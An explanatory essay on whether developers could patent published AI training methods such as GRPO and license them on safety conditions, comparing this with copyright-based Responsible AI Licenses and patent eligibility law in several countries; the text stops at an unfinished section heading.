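# Using patents to attach safety conditions to published AI methods

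## The proposal and the legal ideas behind it

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, and the inventor can waive that right for some people but not others. One proposal in AI governance would use this to promote safety. A developer who invents a new way of training AI models would patent it, publish it, and let anyone use it for free as long as they meet certain safety requirements. Anyone who ignored the requirements would lose permission, and the developer could sue them for infringement.

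In *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, Calvin and Leung (2020) sketched an early version of this proposal. They pointed out that a single company could refuse, on moral grounds, to license its patents to makers of autonomous weapons. They also suggested that several owners could license their patents together through a patent pool, and only to those who commit to shared ethical standards, but warned that a joint refusal to deal might breach antitrust law.

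Developers already attach terms to the AI models they release, mostly through copyright licenses. The case for using patents as well starts from a gap in those licenses.

### A published method and a stranger who uses it

In February 2024 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published a cheaper way to train a language model by trial and error. The usual technique at the time, called PPO, trains a second network alongside the model. This second network, the critic, estimates how well the model ought to do on a given problem, so that training can reward answers that beat the estimate. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the critic. In their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward r, and the group's own average takes the place of the critic's estimate:

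A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The number A_i sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from answer i. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A_i is then about +1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Training without the critic takes considerably less computation, and the model's score on competition mathematics problems still rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

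Others soon had the method running. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and software, wrote its own version. Its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, offers the method "as described in the paper" and gives a short script that trains a small Qwen model, made by Alibaba, in about a day on eight processors. The script needs no DeepSeek model or code. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* explains the version in the chipmaker's own training library. In September 2026, *Euston* (2026), a project on training models to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements, used GRPO through another library, verl.

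When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it withheld the full training recipe and the data, as Meyer (2025) reported in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*. About two weeks later, a Hugging Face project to reproduce R1 already had GRPO working and had released a public script for it. DeepSeek continued to publish, and in January 2026 it described another framework meant to reduce the computing and energy that training takes, according to The Star's *DeepSeek touts new training method as China pushes AI efficiency* (2026).

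If DeepSeek learned that someone was using GRPO to train a model for a purpose it considered dangerous, its legal position would depend on what that person had taken.

### Weights, code and method

A release like DeepSeekMath has several parts. The *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training; the DeepSeekMath 7B download contains roughly seven billion of them. The *code* is the program that trains or runs the model, such as the scripts in DeepSeek's public repository. The *method* is the procedure, here GRPO, which a competent programmer can implement from scratch in any programming language.

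DeepSeek released the DeepSeekMath code under the MIT License, which lets people do almost anything with it, and the weights under a separate model license. The company's October 2023 license agreement, in the copy that came with its later V3 model, is an example of such terms. It forbids military use "in any way", as well as other uses such as harming minors or spreading false information to hurt people (DeepSeek, 2023). Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions. These are behavioral-use clauses of the kind found in Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL).

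The restrictions cover the model and its derivatives, and DeepSeek defined derivatives broadly enough to include a new model trained on the original's outputs to imitate it. They do not cover the accompanying code. They certainly do not cover a Qwen model that a third party has trained with Hugging Face's version of GRPO, because that model takes only the idea from DeepSeek.

Copyright cannot fill the gap, because the American statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes it. The US Copyright Office's *Circular 31* adds formulas and algorithms by name. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* gives juries in the western United States the same rule: "Only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted." Copyright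 therefore covers the wording of the DeepSeekMath paper and the text of DeepSeek's code, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the equation above.

### What a patent would change

A patent can cover the method. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, anyone who "without authority makes, uses, offers to sell, or sells any patented invention" in the United States infringes the patent. The wording does not require copying, so it would not matter that Hugging Face wrote every line itself.

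The University of Iowa's *Claim Construction and Infringement* explains that "patented invention" here means the *claimed* invention. The claims are the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define what it covers, and a person infringes a claim only by doing everything it lists. An imaginary claim for GRPO might cover a method of training a language model by generating several answers to one prompt, scoring each one, comparing each score with the group's average, and adjusting the weights accordingly. DeepSeek's original formula also includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but Hugging Face's trainer leaves this penalty off by default. If the claim listed the penalty as a step, people who ran that trainer on its default settings would not infringe.

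The main infringer of a method claim is whoever carries out its steps, in this case whoever runs the training. Hugging Face, as a distributor, would be less directly involved, although the statute also holds liable anyone who "actively induces" infringement by others.

Companies do patent methods they have published. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google holds a US patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2020), which names the paper's eight authors as inventors.

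The two rights differ in other ways that bear on the proposal. In American law they compare roughly as follows.

| | Copyright | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The code or text as written | The method, as the claims define it |
| Someone who devised the same thing independently | Does not infringe | Infringes, apart from a defense for some earlier commercial users |
| How the owner gets it | Automatically, on writing the work down; an owner normally registers only in order to sue | By applying to a patent office, which examines the application and may refuse it |
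| Cost | Little or nothing | Filing and legal fees, then upkeep fees |
| How long it lasts | The author's life plus 70 years; usually 95 years from publication for a company's work | 20 years from filing |

The law grants copyright easily because it takes little away from anyone else. The work must be original, but the congressional report printed with the statute notes that this does not require novelty. A patent applicant has to show that the invention is new, and then has to pay fees to keep the patent in force. Calvin and Leung list three such fees for a US patent, which for a large company came to $12,600 over the patent's life at 2020 rates. That excludes lawyers' fees and the cost of patents in other countries, each of which requires its own. These sums are trivial for DeepSeek, but they would not be for a university group or a small nonprofit that wanted to put safety conditions on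 a dozen methods in ten countries.

### Permission, conditions and promises

The proposal involves both owning the patent and licensing it. A license is permission to do what a right, such as a patent or copyright, would otherwise forbid. For example, copying DeepSeek's code would infringe copyright if the MIT License did not permit it.

Licenses contain two sorts of term that look alike on the page. A *license condition* is a term on which the permission itself depends. In its 2023 agreement DeepSeek lets people distribute the model "provided that" they do certain things, such as giving each recipient a copy of the license. A company that skips this has no permission to distribute, so its distribution infringes. A *contractual promise* is a term that a party agrees to keep, without the permission hanging on it. The same agreement has the line "You shall require all of Your users" to respect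 the use restrictions. Read by itself, that is a promise. If a company broke it, DeepSeek could sue for breach of contract, but the company might well keep its license in the meantime. (Lawyers can dispute which sort a given sentence is, and DeepSeek's agreement also makes the whole grant "subject to" its terms.)

If someone reads a paper and writes a program that uses its method, the inventor has no contract to enforce, because the reader never agreed to one. A patent, however, binds people without their agreement. Its owner can announce the terms on which others may use the method, and anyone who uses it outside those terms does so "without authority".

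### Pledges, truces and safety conditions

Patent owners have made public announcements of this sort for decades. Contreras's *Patent Pledges* (2015) describes a patent pledge as an owner's voluntary, unpaid commitment to the public, or to a large part of a market, to limit enforcement of its patents. His database held more than 150 pledges in 2015, excluding those made inside standards bodies. By 2020 it held more than 300, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *University of Copenhagen Assumes Stewardship of the Patent Pledge Database*. But "pledge" can refer to quite different commitments, and readers can easily mistake the safety proposal for something companies already do.

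Some patent owners promise never to sue for infringement. In 2006 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three other research institutions committed not to assert certain patents on RNA technology, so that laboratories could get an important class of research supplies. An owner who makes an unconditional promise like this gives up control over how people use the invention.

The defensive pledge, which lapses if the user sues, is far more strategic. Calvin and Leung report that Google lets other companies use a set of its patents as long as they do not bring patent suits against Google. Facebook tried to put a similar term on React, its popular programming toolkit, and gave up after developers objected. DeepSeek's 2023 agreement also ends the patent permission for anyone who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent. Members of the Open Invention Network, who agree not to bring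 patent suits against each other over the Linux operating system, rely on the same logic. These defensive termination clauses only protect the owner and its allies from lawsuits. Because they depend on litigation rather than safety, a company could keep its permission while training a model to design nerve agents, and a careful laboratory could lose its permission by filing the wrong lawsuit.

The safety proposal is a conditional license that lapses if the user behaves unsafely. Its central sentence might read, "You may use this training method free of charge, provided that you test whether each model you train with it could help with biological weapons before you release it, and publish the results." A company that released an untested model would lose permission, and its further use of the method would infringe. Since the offer is open to anyone who qualifies, it is also a pledge in Contreras's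 sense, but it differs from other pledges in that unsafe behavior ends the permission.

Safety conditions may be unusual in patent pledges, but the evidence is weak. Contreras counted 128 commitments to license free of royalties or not to assert patents at all, and 20 to license on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. None of his categories concerns the user's safety practices, but he sorted the pledges by what the owner gives up, so the 128 could include a license with a safety condition. Some owners do set conditions on the user's conduct. In 2014, for example, Tesla promised not to sue anyone who uses its technology "in good faith", which is much vaguer than a safety test.

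### The argument in six premises

The case for the proposal depends on six claims about law, technology and research.

1. A developer can patent the method and still publish it. If publishing destroyed the patent, or patenting required secrecy, the developer would have to choose between sharing the method and controlling it.
2. The people whose conduct matters need the method. A company that can train an equally good model some other way has no reason to accept the conditions.
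3. Permission can lawfully depend on safety conduct, and the condition reaches later users. These include people who get the code, or a model trained with the method, from someone other than the patent owner.
4. The owner can prove a breach, and a court will grant a remedy that changes conduct. A modest payment that the infringer books as a business expense would not be enough.
5. The right reaches the place of the conduct. A US patent gives no control over a training run that takes place entirely in another country where the owner has no patent.
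6. The gain in safety exceeds the harm to research. The condition also falls on people who were never dangerous, and some of them will avoid the method to stay clear of legal trouble.

The argument can still hold if the second and fifth premises are only partly true, because a license that binds half of the developers who matter might still be worth having. There is less room for this with the first premise, because a developer without a patent has nothing to license.

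Premises 2 and 6 are also in tension. The harder a method is to replace, the more power its owner has to hold a careless company to safety conditions, but the more the same license burdens research, including by a graduate student who only wants to try the method.

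## Responsible AI Licenses and the limits of copyright

A developer doesn't need a patent to give a model away while forbidding some uses of it. Responsible AI Licenses, first proposed in 2018, rely mainly on copyright, and attaching one to a model costs nothing. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) explained in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that companies' ethical guidelines are hard to enforce and legislation arrives late, and that a license lets developers limit how their systems are used in the meantime.

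Technical safeguards are a poor substitute for legal terms once a model's weights are public. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) cites research in which deleting just 3% of a model's weights removed its safety training. A patent takes longer to get and costs more than a RAIL, so it is worth having only if it works where RAILs don't.

### One license, clause by clause

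The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* license (2022), whose copyright notice names Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and other contributors. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote a similar license for general use, dated four days earlier.

Under the license's opening grant, each contributor gives the user a free, worldwide and perpetual copyright license to copy, modify and pass on the model and its accompanying code. This grant is "irrevocable" but also "subject to the terms and conditions" that follow.

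An attachment lists eleven forbidden uses, including breaking the law, harassing people, exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm others, giving medical advice, and predicting that someone will commit a crime. Like those in DeepSeek's 2023 agreement, these restrictions cover the model and its derivatives, including imitations trained on its output, but not the code.

Anyone who distributes the model or offers it as an online service can choose their own terms, but must include the forbidden uses in them "as an enforceable provision" and give each recipient a copy of the license. These requirements follow the words "provided that", so they read as license conditions. The ban on the forbidden uses is in a separate paragraph, worded "You cannot use", and only general "subject to" wording ties it to the permission.

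The termination clause in *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* ends the patent license of anyone who brings a patent suit over the model, but no clause ends any permission for misuse. If a man used Stable Diffusion to harass his former wife, the licensor would have to argue that the permission had never covered harassment. An earlier sample license by Contractor and colleagues is much tougher. It lets the licensor respond to a forbidden use by ending the license, disabling the software and demanding the return or destruction of every copy. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* instead reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which does little to stop misuse of a copy on someone's own computer.

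The license grants patent rights as well as copyright. Each contributor licenses any patent claims of its own that its contribution necessarily infringes. If the contributor has no such patents, this clause adds nothing to its control over users, because it has nothing to withhold. (The clause still reassures users that a contributor who does have a patent won't sue them over the model.)

Suppose instead that the contributor has patented the training method. The license's patent grant covers only the released model and code, so someone who reads the paper and trains a different model gets no permission. But the use restrictions don't cover the code. If the released code carries out the patented method, people could run it to train new models without accepting any use restrictions. A developer who wanted to attach safety conditions to a method would therefore need different license terms.

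### How many models carry these licenses

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted licenses on Hugging Face in January 2024. Of the 174,163 model repositories that had a license, 41,700 used a RAIL. That was 24%, up from 1% in September 2022. By downloads, RAILs ranked fourth, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

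The same study compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and reduced them to 22 types. Almost all the licenses restrict discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, while only some deal with medical or military uses. Nearly every clause prohibits a use. One of the few that call for a precaution is about telling end users of a system's known dangers. None of the 22 types would require a developer to test a model before releasing it, which is the sort of condition the patent proposal is meant to impose.

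A year later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million Hugging Face repositories and reported RAILs on 12.1% of models and open-source licenses on 61.5%. These appear to be percentages of the roughly 650,000 repositories that had any license, since 61.5% of all 1.7 million would be over a million. If so, about 79,000 models had a RAIL, which is under 5% of all the repositories.

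So the number of RAIL models almost doubled while their share of licensed models halved. The comparison is rough because the 2024 study counted the 3,566 repositories under Meta's Llama 2 license separately from RAILs, whereas the 2025 study treats all licenses with behavioral-use clauses as RAILs. If this difference affects the result, it makes the fall in share look smaller than it was. Repository counts are also a crude measure of influence, since anyone who uploads a modified Stable Diffusion adds one.

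Major developers differ on whether to include behavioral-use clauses in their licenses. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues listed Llama, Google's Gemma and the Falcon models among those with such clauses, and Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among those without. Some developers have switched. Stable Diffusion went from a restrictive license to an open-source one and back again. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT License, which has none. McDuff and colleagues connect these switches to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court. Whatever DeepSeek's reasons were, a company that drops restrictions that cost it nothing from its best-known model seems unlikely to pay for patents to impose new ones.

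### Failures that a patent could cure

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human author to exercise "creative control" over a work. Developers choose the training data and procedure, but no person chooses the billions of numbers that training produces. Henderson and Lemley compare this to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which the Office does not treat as authorship. They add that weights are functional, and the copyright statute excludes procedures and methods of operation.

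Developers could argue that they can sometimes edit a particular behavior by hand, that the weights are a database of training material that they own, or that the model has memorized certain passages. Henderson and Lemley find these arguments weak. Hand edits affect only a small part of a model's behavior, and AI companies have themselves told courts that memorization is rare. The two scholars are predicting how American courts would rule, and a court could disagree.

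A patent on a training method would avoid the problem, because the owner doesn't have to show that anyone authored the weights. However, the patent would have to cover how people make or run the model, not the weights themselves. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, describes weights as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions".

If copyright fails, a developer can try to sue for breach of contract. American courts disagree about whether that works when the contract restricts copying that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced such a contract, and many courts have followed it. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a contract claim against Google by Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to use its terms of service to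 recreate rights that belong to copyright law. A California judge reached a similar result in 2024, when the social media company X sued a firm that had collected public posts from its site. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst under this reasoning, and responsible-use terms to do somewhat better.

A patent owner who sues for infringement does not need a contract, so this dispute would not arise.

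Even a solid copyright might not support a ban on misuse. Copyright gives its owner control over acts such as copying, adapting and distributing a work, but much less clearly over what people do with a copy they lawfully have. As Henderson and Lemley explain, an appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that an owner can enforce the terms of an open-source license through copyright. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a computer game's terms of use, the Ninth Circuit required a connection between the term the user broke and the rights copyright grants. A duty to pass on the license when distributing a model has that connection, but a rule against harassing people may lack it, which would make the rule only a contractual promise.

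Patent law looks better here, because using an invention without permission is itself infringement. But what counts as use depends on the patent. If the patent covers a training method, a company that uses the method without running the required safety tests infringes. Someone who downloads the finished model and harasses people with it has not carried out any step of the training. The patent would therefore be much more useful for enforcing conditions on developers than for preventing the misuses that RAILs list.

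Re-implementation is the clearest gap in copyright, as the many independent versions of GRPO show, but its importance depends on how much it costs to start again. Contractor and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 had reportedly cost over $10 million to train. Few people could avoid a license on weights like those by training their own. It is far easier to avoid the license on a method that someone can program from a paper and run in a day on eight processors. Patents would help most where a published technique is valuable and cheap to reproduce.

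The last problem is that contract terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. Suppose a user posts thousands of a model's answers online and a competitor trains on them. The competitor made no agreement with the developer, and Henderson and Lemley point out that the terms don't attach to the output. The same problem arises if someone re-uploads a model without its license. If the developer holds a valid copyright in the model, it could still act against people who copy the re-uploaded version. Otherwise, it could pursue only the person who broke the agreement. A patent would bind all of these people if they used the patented method, but it would not stop the competitor from training on the answers in some other way.

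### Failures that a patent would share

Many behavioral-use clauses are vague. Contractor and colleagues cite the license for JSON, a common data format, which says that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil." Most people can persuade themselves that they comply. The RAIL clauses are more specific but still open to dispute. For instance, it is unclear whether a chatbot that suggests a remedy for a headache is giving "medical advice". Developers don't always enforce such terms in their own products. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even though their providers' terms prohibited such uses.

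A patent license that demanded "responsible" training would be just as vague. Naming a specific test and a result that the developer must publish would fix this, and a copyright license could do that equally well.

RAILs are also unclear about who can enforce them. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass him online. He could not tell from the license whether he could sue the stranger, whether BigScience could, or whether the company that improved the model had any duty to act. If BigScience owned a patent, it could sue anyone who used its invention without permission, which would settle part of this. The harassed person would still have no right to sue, and nobody would have to sue on his behalf.

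A developer also has to discover a breach before it can act, and this may be harder with a patent than with copyright. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues described tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Software can detect that a project contains licensed code, but not what people do with it. McDuff and colleagues suggest hiding fingerprints in models and watermarks in their output. Both methods require the suspected model or its output to contain something from the developer. A model that a stranger trained from scratch with a published method contains none of the developer's weights or code, and the training happens on private computers.

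Henderson and Lemley wrote that, as of 2025, no model creator had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or a court order, although some had suspended users' accounts. They thought there were perfect test cases, because people had used open image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, which plainly breached the license terms. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators over this, but the companies that made the models did not.

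Henderson and Lemley don't think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, since many of these companies are very large and some lawyers would take such cases for free. They suspect the legal case is too uncertain. If so, a more certain right, such as a patent, might lead to more lawsuits. But a developer may also have little to gain from suing people who harm someone else, and a patent would not change that. The lack of lawsuits fits both explanations. Developers who intend to rely on patents would do well to say in advance who will pay for enforcement.

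### Whether licenses can work without lawsuits

Contractor and colleagues argue that RAIL licenses can deter misuse without a lawsuit, because large organizations have their lawyers check the license of any software they use, and these lawyers will avoid a forbidden use rather than risk expensive litigation. Public terms also show what a developer considers unacceptable, and other developers can adopt the same norm. The group behind the licenses treats them as part of a larger system. Its page on the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* places them alongside ethical charters and model cards (documents that describe a model's purpose and limits).

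Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can deter people, at least those who could be found and held to account. He thinks the license could have posed a stronger threat by requiring distributors to enforce their terms and report suspected violations, and by allowing the victims of misuse to sue. Contractor and colleagues concede that licenses "are only useful if they are enforced" and that unenforced ones could become a way of looking ethical. They propose that developers keep public lists of violations and get free legal help to act on them together.

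The deterrence argument is plausible for a bank or hospital whose lawyers read licenses, but much less so for an anonymous harasser. The adoption figures can't show whether the licenses deter misuse, because they count the terms developers attach, not what users then do. A patent could worry those lawyers more, which is a real advantage, but it would have no more effect than a RAIL on people who neither read terms nor expect to be caught.

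Some governments already rely on licenses. Under California's AI Transparency Act, AI providers must require their licensees to preserve hidden labels in generated content, and must revoke a license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled them. Henderson and Lemley warn lawmakers not to count on such private terms before a court has tested them, and would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit. They also cite the lawyer Kate Downing, who argued in a 2023 essay that AI licensing can't balance "open" with "responsible".

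The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that anyone may run, study, change and share, objects to the restrictions even if they work. In April 2026 it called RAILs unethical in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It argues that developers can still use these licenses to exercise power over users despite the use restrictions, and that RAILs do not require developers to supply what users need to control their own computing, such as the training data and source code. It also thinks that refusing people a program can prevent good uses of it. Slashdot's *FSF* quotes its earlier, related complaint that Meta's Llama 3.1 license gave the company powers that only elected lawmakers should have.

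RAIL's supporters can point out that the Foundation's preferred "copyleft" licenses are restrictive too, since they require anyone who distributes a modified program to share the source code on the same terms. But copyleft lets people run the program for any purpose, and its main conditions concern copying and distribution, which copyright plainly covers. RAILs restrict the purposes people may use the software for, so they are more controversial among free-software advocates and harder to defend as copyright conditions.

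Contractor and colleagues present licenses as a complement to legislation that moves too slowly. This is a reasonable defense of the democratic legitimacy of a rule against using a model to exploit children, which few people would dispute. The defense is weaker for a rule such as a ban on all medical advice, because one company's caution could block a useful service that a legislature might have allowed.

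Patents would strengthen the Foundation's objection, because people who reject a developer's terms could no longer avoid them by writing their own program from the published paper.

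## Which AI methods can be patented, and when

A developer can attach safety conditions this way only if it can get a patent. Training a model consists largely of arithmetic, which has always been hard to patent. A training method must first be *eligible*, meaning that it is the kind of thing patents can cover. It must also be new and not obvious to a skilled person, and the application must describe it well enough for others to carry it out. Eligibility is the most disputed of these requirements in software cases. Researchers can also accidentally lose the chance to patent a method by publishing it too soon, because it then no longer counts as new.

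### What American courts reject

The US patent statute allows patents on any new and useful "process", but the courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about a computerized way of settling financial trades through a middleman. A court first asks whether the claim as a whole is "directed to" an abstract idea, such as a calculation or a business practice. If it is, the claim needs an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than the idea itself, and running the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough.

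In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, applied this test to machine learning for the first time. Recentive Analytics had sued the broadcaster Fox over four patents on scheduling live events and choosing which programs to show in each region. *CAFC Weighs In On Machine Learning In Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp* (Gokhale, 2025) reproduces one claim. In it, a computer takes in details such as venue availability and ticket prices, trains a model on past events, produces a schedule that serves the user's goals, and revises it when conditions change. The patent allowed "any suitable machine learning technique".

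Recentive argued that repeated training and real-time updates were technical advances, but the court answered that they are "incident to the very nature of machine learning". IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) recounts that Recentive had conceded that its patents claimed no specific way of improving the algorithm, and that scheduling events faster than people could did not make the patents eligible. But the court limited its ruling to patents that apply generic machine learning to new data, and said that the field may well produce eligible improvements. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 8, 2025, according to its docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025).

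The Federal Circuit ruled against AI patents in two 2026 decisions, neither of which sets a precedent. In February it threw out a university patent on processing questions in ordinary language, which the owners had asserted against Amazon's Echo devices. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Keeps Defense Win in AI Patent Case at Federal Circuit* (2026), the trial judge had found that the patent described a desired result rather than a specific solution. Dinsmore's *Natural Language Processing Patent Invalidated as Subject Matter Ineligible* attributes the ruling to the rule against patenting known AI in a new field. In the second case, on dental technology, the claims covered a generic deep-learning device. Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026) stresses that the court again announced no general bar on deep-learning patents.

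### What the US patent office accepts

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had applied for a patent on something closer to GRPO. A model that learns a second task often loses its skill at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method estimates how important each weight is to the first task and then discourages training from changing the important ones. In its best-known form, elastic weight consolidation, training tries to minimize

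L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here L_new is the model's error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after the first task, F_i is the weight's estimated importance, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. If one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1, changing the first adds a penalty a hundred times as large as changing the second by the same amount.

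In March 2025, a panel of the USPTO's appeal board upheld an examiner's finding in *Ex parte Desjardins* that the invention was obvious, and decided on its own initiative that it was also an abstract idea. In September, a higher panel that included the office's director, John Squires, reversed the second finding. It accepted that the claim contains a mathematical calculation, but found that the claim as a whole improves how the model itself works, because one model can learn several tasks in succession and needs less storage than several separate models would.

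Recentive's claims would have covered almost any model used to schedule events and left the learning process unchanged, while DeepMind's specified a change to that process. Both decisions therefore fit a rule that the inventor must improve the machine learning rather than just use it. Under that rule, a claim to the GRPO equation alone would fail, but a claim to a training method that needs less computation because it removes the critic has a good chance.

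The decisions also came from different bodies, which matters for enforcing a patent. The USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025) made *Desjardins* binding on the office's judges, and the USPTO added the decision to the examiners' manual by memo. Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* reports that by late December the board had relied on *Desjardins* to approve claims to an AI business method. Many patent lawyers celebrated, according to IPWatchdog's *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025). But the office's decisions do not bind the federal courts, where patent owners have to sue. None of the three Federal Circuit cases involved a new training procedure, so how that court would treat one is an educated guess.

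The office's position could also change during a patent's life, since a patent filed in 2026 would run until 2046. Coke Morgan Stewart, the office's former acting director, complained in November 2026 that the system's "rules can change substantially with each administration". In *IP at a Crossroads*, Stewart (2026) wants Congress to settle eligibility by statute. A bill to do so, the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, had a Senate hearing in July. The advocacy group C4IP (2026) told senators that the present rules shut out many inventions involving computers and drive investment elsewhere. *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (McDermott, 2026) reported that witnesses argued both sides. Large technology companies have not always wanted broader eligibility. Calvin and Leung quote a 2014 brief in which Google, Amazon and Facebook called abstract software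 patents "a plague on computer-related industries".

Congress had not passed the bill when Stewart spoke. Ten days later the Supreme Court declined to hear two more eligibility cases about computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). *Alice* and *Recentive* therefore still govern in court.

An eligible method can still be refused a patent because it is obvious. *Desjardins* left the finding of obviousness in place, so DeepMind still had no patent six years and eight months after its American filing date. An inventor generally can't sue for infringement until the patent office grants the patent. If a safety condition took that long to become enforceable, the method might already be out of date.

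### Europe and Britain

The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs and mathematical methods "as such", but an applicant can easily get past this exclusion. The European Patent Office requires the claimed subject matter to have *technical character*, and including any piece of hardware, however ordinary, is enough. The next test is harder to pass. The examiner sets aside any features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character, then asks whether the rest would have been obvious.

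If a developer claimed GRPO running on a set of processors, the processors would satisfy the first test, but a European examiner would then ask what technical problem the group average helps to solve. Steering a robot is a technical purpose, but answering competition mathematics questions probably is not. European examiners don't usually count faster calculation alone as a technical effect, unless the inventor designed the method around how a particular kind of computer works. So a training method that mainly saves computation could succeed on that basis in the United States but fail in Europe.

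British courts followed a stricter approach for nearly twenty years and gave it up in February 2026. Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a system that uses a neural network to recommend music and other files that provoke a similar emotional response. The patent office refused, the High Court overruled the office, and the Court of Appeal restored the refusal. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that a neural network is a computer program, because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data, whatever machine runs it. But the court also held that the invention is more than a program as such, because the claimed system needs hardware.

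This was a limited victory. The court adopted the European practice of filtering out non-technical features but declined to define how British examiners should apply this filter, since nobody in Britain had done so before. It sent the application back to the patent office, which still had to apply the filter and then test for novelty and obviousness.

A safety purpose does not make an AI method easier to patent. In *What is Responsible AI, and is it patentable?*, the patent attorney Broderick advises that a claim to "more responsible" AI is almost certainly too vague, and that applicants should identify a specific technical problem, such as energy use. An inventor who found a way to make models refuse dangerous requests would have to explain how the training differs, not just why society would benefit.

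### China's examination rules and ethics test

China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) translates the Chinese patent office's revised examination guidelines, effective January 1, 2026. An algorithm can form part of a patentable invention if the invention as a whole uses technical means to solve a technical problem. Two worked examples show what the office does and does not consider inventive.

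In one example, an applicant trains a model to count ships in photographs. Someone had already used the same steps to count fruit on trees, and the applicant changed only what was in the pictures, so the application fails. In the other, an applicant grades scrap steel by size from photographs of untidy heaps. An earlier method already used a neural network to identify types of scrap steel, but this applicant rearranged the network's layers to pick out edges and textures in the heap, so the application succeeds. This distinction is close to the one in *Recentive*, although the Chinese office treats it as a question of inventiveness rather than eligibility.

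The guidelines also call for applicants to describe a model's structure and the steps and parameters needed to train it. One example is an application for a system that predicts cancer from blood tests and a photograph of the patient's face. It fails because it doesn't identify which of dozens of blood measurements matter and includes no data to show that the predictions work. A developer seeking a Chinese patent may therefore have to reveal more than DeepSeek did about R1, whose full recipe it withheld. This suits the safety proposal, since the developer intends to publish anyway.

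China has also added an ethics test for AI, under revised guidelines that took effect in January (EPO, *China Patent Examination Guidelines 2026*). Its patent law already barred inventions that break the law, offend social morality or harm the public interest. According to Xu (2026), *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications*, examiners used to apply this bar mainly to inherently criminal inventions, such as methods of forging documents, and to a few moral cases, such as human cloning. They now also check how an AI system collects and labels data, sets rules and makes recommendations. The guidelines rule out patents on a shop display that secretly uses facial recognition to learn which mattresses customers like, and on a self-driving car that considers pedestrians' age and sex when choosing whom to hit. An official quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster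 CGTN (2025) said the change was meant to keep AI within the law and social ethics.

This can work against the safety proposal. The examiner judges the invention, not the conduct of the people who will later use it. Refusing a patent doesn't ban the invention. As far as patent law is concerned, anyone in China may build the rejected car, and no owner can attach conditions to it. A developer might want to patent a dangerous training technique so they can deny everyone permission to use it, but China won't grant the patent because the technique is dangerous.

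### A paper posted on March 1

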